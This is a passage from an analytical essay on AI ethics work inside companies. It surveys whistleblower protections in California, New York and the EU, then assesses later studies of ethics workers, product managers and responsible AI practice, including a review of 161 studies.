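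Suppose someone in Dave's position discovers that a speech recognition product often misunderstands one group of speakers. Even at a frontier developer, the rules on catastrophic risk would not protect him, because they cover a different kind of harm on a far larger scale. He would have to rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which already existed when Dave gave his interview. It protects employees in every industry who report to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to correct the problem what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. He might reasonably believe that the product broke discrimination law if it screened job applicants, but he might have no violation to report if it only transcribed voice messages. Dave's statement that he had no protections was therefore too broad, because the law covered reports of illegal conduct, but it may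 well have been right about the lawful harms that ethics workers spend much of their time on.

A recent case shows that disputes over ordinary products do occur. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes a worker at the US Department of Veterans Affairs who had data showing that an AI tool was hurting veterans' claims. The department approved his blog post and then let him go. However, federal employees have whistleblower rights that do not extend to staff at private technology companies.

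New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. It covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety, even when nobody has broken the law. It might protect someone who reports a biased medical product, but probably not someone who reports a biased transcription service. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026)), but the invitation did not change who has legal protection.

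The U.S. Congress has not enacted a law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. It would prohibit employers from punishing people who report AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations. The non-profit National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for its passage in October 2026.

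Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence (eucrim, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Contractors and suppliers qualify as well as employees but, according to AIWI, only if EU law governs their contracts. Some member states may be slow to apply the change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

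Here too, protection depends on whether the company may have broken a rule. The AI Act does not yet apply in full, because an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed part of it shortly before the August date (Reed Smith, 2026). A company cannot yet violate the postponed duties. A worker who reported an unfair product might still be protected under the directive's older provisions on consumer protection, product safety or data protection. Kinstellar notes that these provisions already covered some AI-related reports.

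## Reception and the evidence since 2023

Many people learned of the 2023 study through summaries. Stanford HAI published its article on 21 June 2023, days after the conference, and Ali and colleagues followed with their policy brief on 7 December. Al Jazeera reported on the brief the next day. By April 2026, Crossref, a registry of academic publications, listed 66 works that cited the paper.

### What changed in the retelling

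According to a Stanford HAI article, Ali hypothesised that companies' principles would be decoupled from the work of their product teams, and that ethics workers would have to sell their services to one team after another. Many of her predictions then "panned out". In the paper, however, Ali and colleagues say they applied the theory only after a first reading of the interviews. Both accounts could be true, since Ali may have had expectations from the start. But a theory applied to finished interviews runs much less risk of failing than a prediction does, so the article makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

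The article correctly reports that 21 of the 25 interviewees had worked on responsible AI, but in the brief Ali and colleagues wrote that they had interviewed "25 AI ethics practitioners". The error hardly affects the findings, though a reader of the brief would not guess that the researchers had also interviewed a sceptic like Siva, the director who had never needed his company's fairness team.

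Two other statements in the brief go further beyond the evidence. One is that relatively few companies have made significant changes to their operations since publishing AI principles. That may be true, but 25 interviews at an unstated number of companies cannot establish it. The other is that product managers frequently see responsible AI work as stalling launches or putting revenue at risk. The paper's evidence for this is mainly the accounts of ethics workers who had negotiated with such managers.

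The brief describes a "stark gap between company policy and practice", which is policy–practice decoupling. The interviews support this diagnosis better than the paper's preferred one, means–ends decoupling, so the brief improves on the paper in this respect.

### Ethics entrepreneurs in later research

In 2025, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu's *RAI Advocacy* cited the study for the lack of buy-in that hampers responsible AI work. It also borrowed the term "ethics entrepreneurs" and extended it to people whose job descriptions don't include that work. Of the 22 advocates interviewed, only eight had responsible AI in their job descriptions. Six more trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the other eight raised the subject when it came up in their work. People who do this work unasked have even less authority than the ethics workers in the 2023 study, who were hired to do it. Sixteen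 of the 22 advocates worked at the same company as two of the researchers.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, developed the concepts much further. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 people in the United States who did applied AI ethics work at eight technology companies. Their design resembles the 2023 study's, but they documented their analysis more fully. Two researchers coded ten of the interviews and discussed their differences, and the paper cites participants by number after most claims, so readers can count how many people support each one.

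The researchers asked separately whether ethics workers established lasting practices and whether those practices changed products. The 2023 interviews had often left that distinction unclear.

Ahlawat and colleagues found considerable progress on the first question. Some ethics teams had at first begged product teams to attend optional reviews, but later won the support of leaders who made the reviews compulsory. Seven participants described set release procedures in which named people approved a product at each of several checkpoints. Others had built fairness measures into the software that engineers already used to compare versions of a product, so engineers saw the fairness results next to the business results without having to ask anyone.

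Products changed less than procedures did. Ethics workers had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, because fixes were much more likely than measurements to interfere with a product team's goals. Twelve participants had little insight into how product teams made their final decisions. One scientist was told "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think" after joining the preparations for a major launch three months before the release date, even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

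That case comes closer to means–ends decoupling than anything in the 2023 interviews. The company had a policy and staff carried out the analysis, but the launch did not depend on the result. This is still one person's account, and the scientist may have persuaded the team to make some changes anyway. Ahlawat and colleagues also found that compulsory reviews gave ethics workers more leverage in negotiations, even if product teams still made the final decision.

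The arguments that worked best were that regulators would require a change or that it would improve the product. Kate, the ethics worker who avoided the word "fairness", had used the second. Ahlawat and colleagues show that, as a result, problems that fit neither argument rarely received attention. Companies concentrated instead on matters that existing or likely laws covered, faults that affected many users, and public crises. The researchers call this "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can release.

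The study also complicates the proposal to give ethics workers more authority. Nine participants saw their main contribution as supplying good analysis and felt they lacked the background to decide how to balance ethics against other goals. The scientist with three months to prepare was frustrated by the compromises product teams made for speed, but still thought product managers should decide. Some of these people may have adjusted their ambitions to the power they had. Even so, a company that wants someone who can block a launch may have to look beyond its current ethics team.

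Job security was another concern. Several participants lost their jobs in layoffs shortly before or after their interviews, and one said a team's work could be "wiped out overnight". Even ethics workers who keep their jobs can be cut off from their contacts by a reorganisation.

### What product teams say

In both studies, most of the evidence about product managers came from people who had to persuade them. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) studied the managers directly in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewing 25 product managers in the United States and surveying 303 people in product management or related jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. All the participants used generative AI in their daily work or were building it into products.

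Smith and colleagues dispute the view that product managers are gatekeepers who decide whether an ethical concern will stop a product, a view they attribute to the 2023 study among other works. Their interviewees saw themselves more as guardrails, upholding standards that senior managers had set. At larger companies, some assumed that another team had already dealt with the ethical questions. One of them, Peter, said he trusted that colleagues had approved a tool before it reached him. Siva had assumed instead that each product team looked after its own standards. If people in the same company hold both assumptions, an ethical problem can go unaddressed.

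Smith and colleagues disagree with Ali and colleagues less than the contrast between guardrails and gatekeepers suggests. The 2023 paper described product managers as having authority over product decisions, but it also reported that leaders set the launch dates. A manager can control a team's schedule and still have little freedom to delay a release. Self-description is also biased, since a person who says that the real decisions are made higher up disclaims some responsibility for them. Smith and colleagues recognise this problem and ask where responsibility ends up if everybody points to the level above.

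The product managers confirm what the ethics workers had said about incentives. Jae, one of the interviewees, explained that promotions depended heavily on shipping products, so a company that stopped people from shipping and gave them no other way forward was heading for disaster. In the survey, 77% of respondents named uncertainty about what responsibility looks like as a challenge, and 37% named a lack of incentives. Sienna had also complained of uncertainty, which seems to trouble the people who receive ethical advice as much as those who give it.

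About 80% of respondents had adopted at least one responsible AI practice. They mostly chose practices that a person can adopt without much help, such as protecting private data (47%). Fewer had tested for bias (30%) or done adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave (14%). Every practice was more common where leaders were committed to responsible AI or the company had relevant principles or policies. The largest difference was in adversarial testing, with the odds of doing it 14.4 times as high where the company had a policy on generative AI.

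Smith and colleagues describe this as making the practice up to fourteen times more likely, but the figure compares odds, not probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of people without such a policy did adversarial testing. Their odds would be 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.4 gives odds of about 0.76, or a probability of about 43%, which is less than nine times 5%. That would still be a large difference, but the survey cannot show that the policy caused it, because a company that takes risk seriously may well introduce both a policy and testing.

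The survey's sample also only loosely matches the technology companies in the 2023 study. Only half of the respondents called themselves product managers, and almost a quarter worked in product marketing. A fifth worked in information technology, and many of the rest worked in manufacturing, retail or finance. Google funded the research. A large Californian technology company sent the interview invitation to its employees and partners, with a promise that the company would not see the data.

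The ethics workers in the 2023 study sometimes gave up on indifferent teams, so they may have known the friendly ones best. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied the people such an approach leaves out. They call them non-champions, staff with no formal responsibility for ethics and no prior enthusiasm for it.

The researchers spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation in 2023. Its governance team offered training, templates and personal coaching, so a lack of organisational support did not seem to be the problem. Yet data scientists did the minimum. One skipped the questions on fairness and filled in only the parts of a template that helped with her immediate task. One team completed its forms afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible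 concerns, the data scientist immediately said that the project had none.

Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage had taught staff to associate unfair AI with race and gender, so they saw no risk in projects that involved neither. The researchers built a system that generates short stories about unexpected harm from a practitioner's own product. In one story, software for scheduling repairs neglects a rarely used lift that a disabled employee depends on. They tested the stories with 29 practitioners, most of them non-champions. Practitioners who read the stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary examples, and found five times as many new categories of harm.

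This was a short test, and the researchers say that lasting changes in attitude would take years to observe. Nahar and colleagues' direct observations of project teams may matter more than the test. The organisation already had many of the procedures ethics workers were asking for. Staff there treated responsible AI as less urgent than client deadlines, much as Sam's colleagues had, but they also thought it irrelevant to their work, and extra time would not have changed that. The study covered only one organisation, so it is not evidence of how common the attitude is.

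### A review of 161 studies

The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), in which Deng, Balayn and colleagues review 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry. They began with 45 papers they already knew, then searched several academic databases and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only studies based on interviews, surveys, workshops or other direct research with practitioners.

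Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI work had become more professional. Papers from before 2023 mostly describe improvised work by individual advocates, and several report developers who discovered bias by accident or acted only after public criticism. More recent papers describe specialised jobs, written internal policies, oversight committees and established procedures for testing fairness. Some companies count documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Many practitioners who first saw fairness toolkits when researchers showed them now use and adapt the toolkits in their own work.

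The 2023 study's picture of ethics workers going from team to team does not capture this. But some of the contrast may reflect differences between companies more than change over time. Ahlawat and colleagues found compulsory release reviews in interviews they conducted in 2023, the year the study appeared, and a few of Ali's interviewees had described something similar. Publication also lags behind practice; for example, Nahar and colleagues published their 2023 observations in 2025.

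Interviewing the same people again gives better evidence of change. Vaast, whose work is in the review, interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. By the second round, the practitioners saw a broader shift towards treating AI ethics as important. A change of sample cannot explain this finding, though the finding concerns perceived importance rather than influence over products.

The review is much less encouraging about priorities. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Only 54 of the papers appeared before 2023, so even if all of those mention the problem, at least 67 of the 107 later papers do too.

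According to Deng and colleagues, responsible AI teams are still badly understaffed, and product teams' budgets and timetables leave too little time for thorough evaluations. Leaders resist when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups, which the 2023 study did not include, find it even harder to support such work because they are struggling to survive. The review gives the same figure, more than 120 papers, for a lack of expertise and training. This problem received less attention in the 2023 study, and giving people authority would not solve it, because a reviewer with the power to stop a launch can still choose the wrong measure of fairness or misread the result.

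A company can employ ethics professionals and still give ethics low priority. It can hire a fairness specialist, adopt a policy and require a test while still promoting product managers for launching on time. The specialist makes it more likely that someone finds a problem before the launch. The company's response to the problem still depends on who can delay the product and how a delay would affect them, which a new job title or test does not change.

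Deng and colleagues also warn that formal procedures can turn into symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts reviews and documents that satisfy regulators but barely change its practices or risks. They cite Lauren Edelman's research on personnel departments, which showed that after the United States passed laws against discrimination, employers created procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good conduct, even where treatment of workers had not improved. Ari Waldman later described a similar pattern in corporate privacy work. Deng and colleagues suggest that the same pattern may already be emerging in responsible AI. The forms that Nahar and colleagues saw staff complete retroactively would be an example.

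Symbolic compliance makes progress hard to judge from the outside. A company that has reformed and one that only produces the documentation would both have committees, policies and regular tests. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know which launches changed because of a review, and companies seldom publish that. Deng and colleagues therefore want regulators to make companies show how they acted on the risks they identified, rather than file more paperwork.

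In the count of 120 papers, one that mentions low priority in passing counts as much as one that studied it closely, and the review does not report how many papers looked for the problem and failed to find it. Most of the evidence also comes from interviews, as in the 2023 study. Interviews were the main method in 106 papers, with an average of 27 participants, close to Ali's 25. Only three papers reported contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people while they work, and only two reported controlled experiments. If people who volunteer to discuss responsible AI are unusually frustrated or unusually committed, the interview studies will all share that bias.

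Some of the review's statistics need correcting. Deng and colleagues report in one place that about 80% of the papers included participants from the United States, but elsewhere give the American share as 38%. The higher figure is probably right because it comes with a count, 130 of 161 papers. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues also report that interview samples ranged from 12 to 55 people with a standard deviation of almost 26, which is impossible because a standard deviation cannot be much more than half the range. These errors do not affect the main themes, but they are a reason to treat the exact numbers with caution.

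Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that qualified for the review. They knew the field well, but their employment or their own research also gave them a stake in it. Working at Microsoft might have inclined some of them to emphasise progress, although their account of understaffing and pressure from leaders is unflattering to large companies.

The most important gap is the limited research on generative AI. Most of the studies deal with older machine learning, such as models that predict or classify, and only some of those from 2025 focus on generative AI. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether findings about accountability, expertise and organisational support also apply to developing large generative models. They call for research inside frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where faster work and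 higher stakes may create different pressures.
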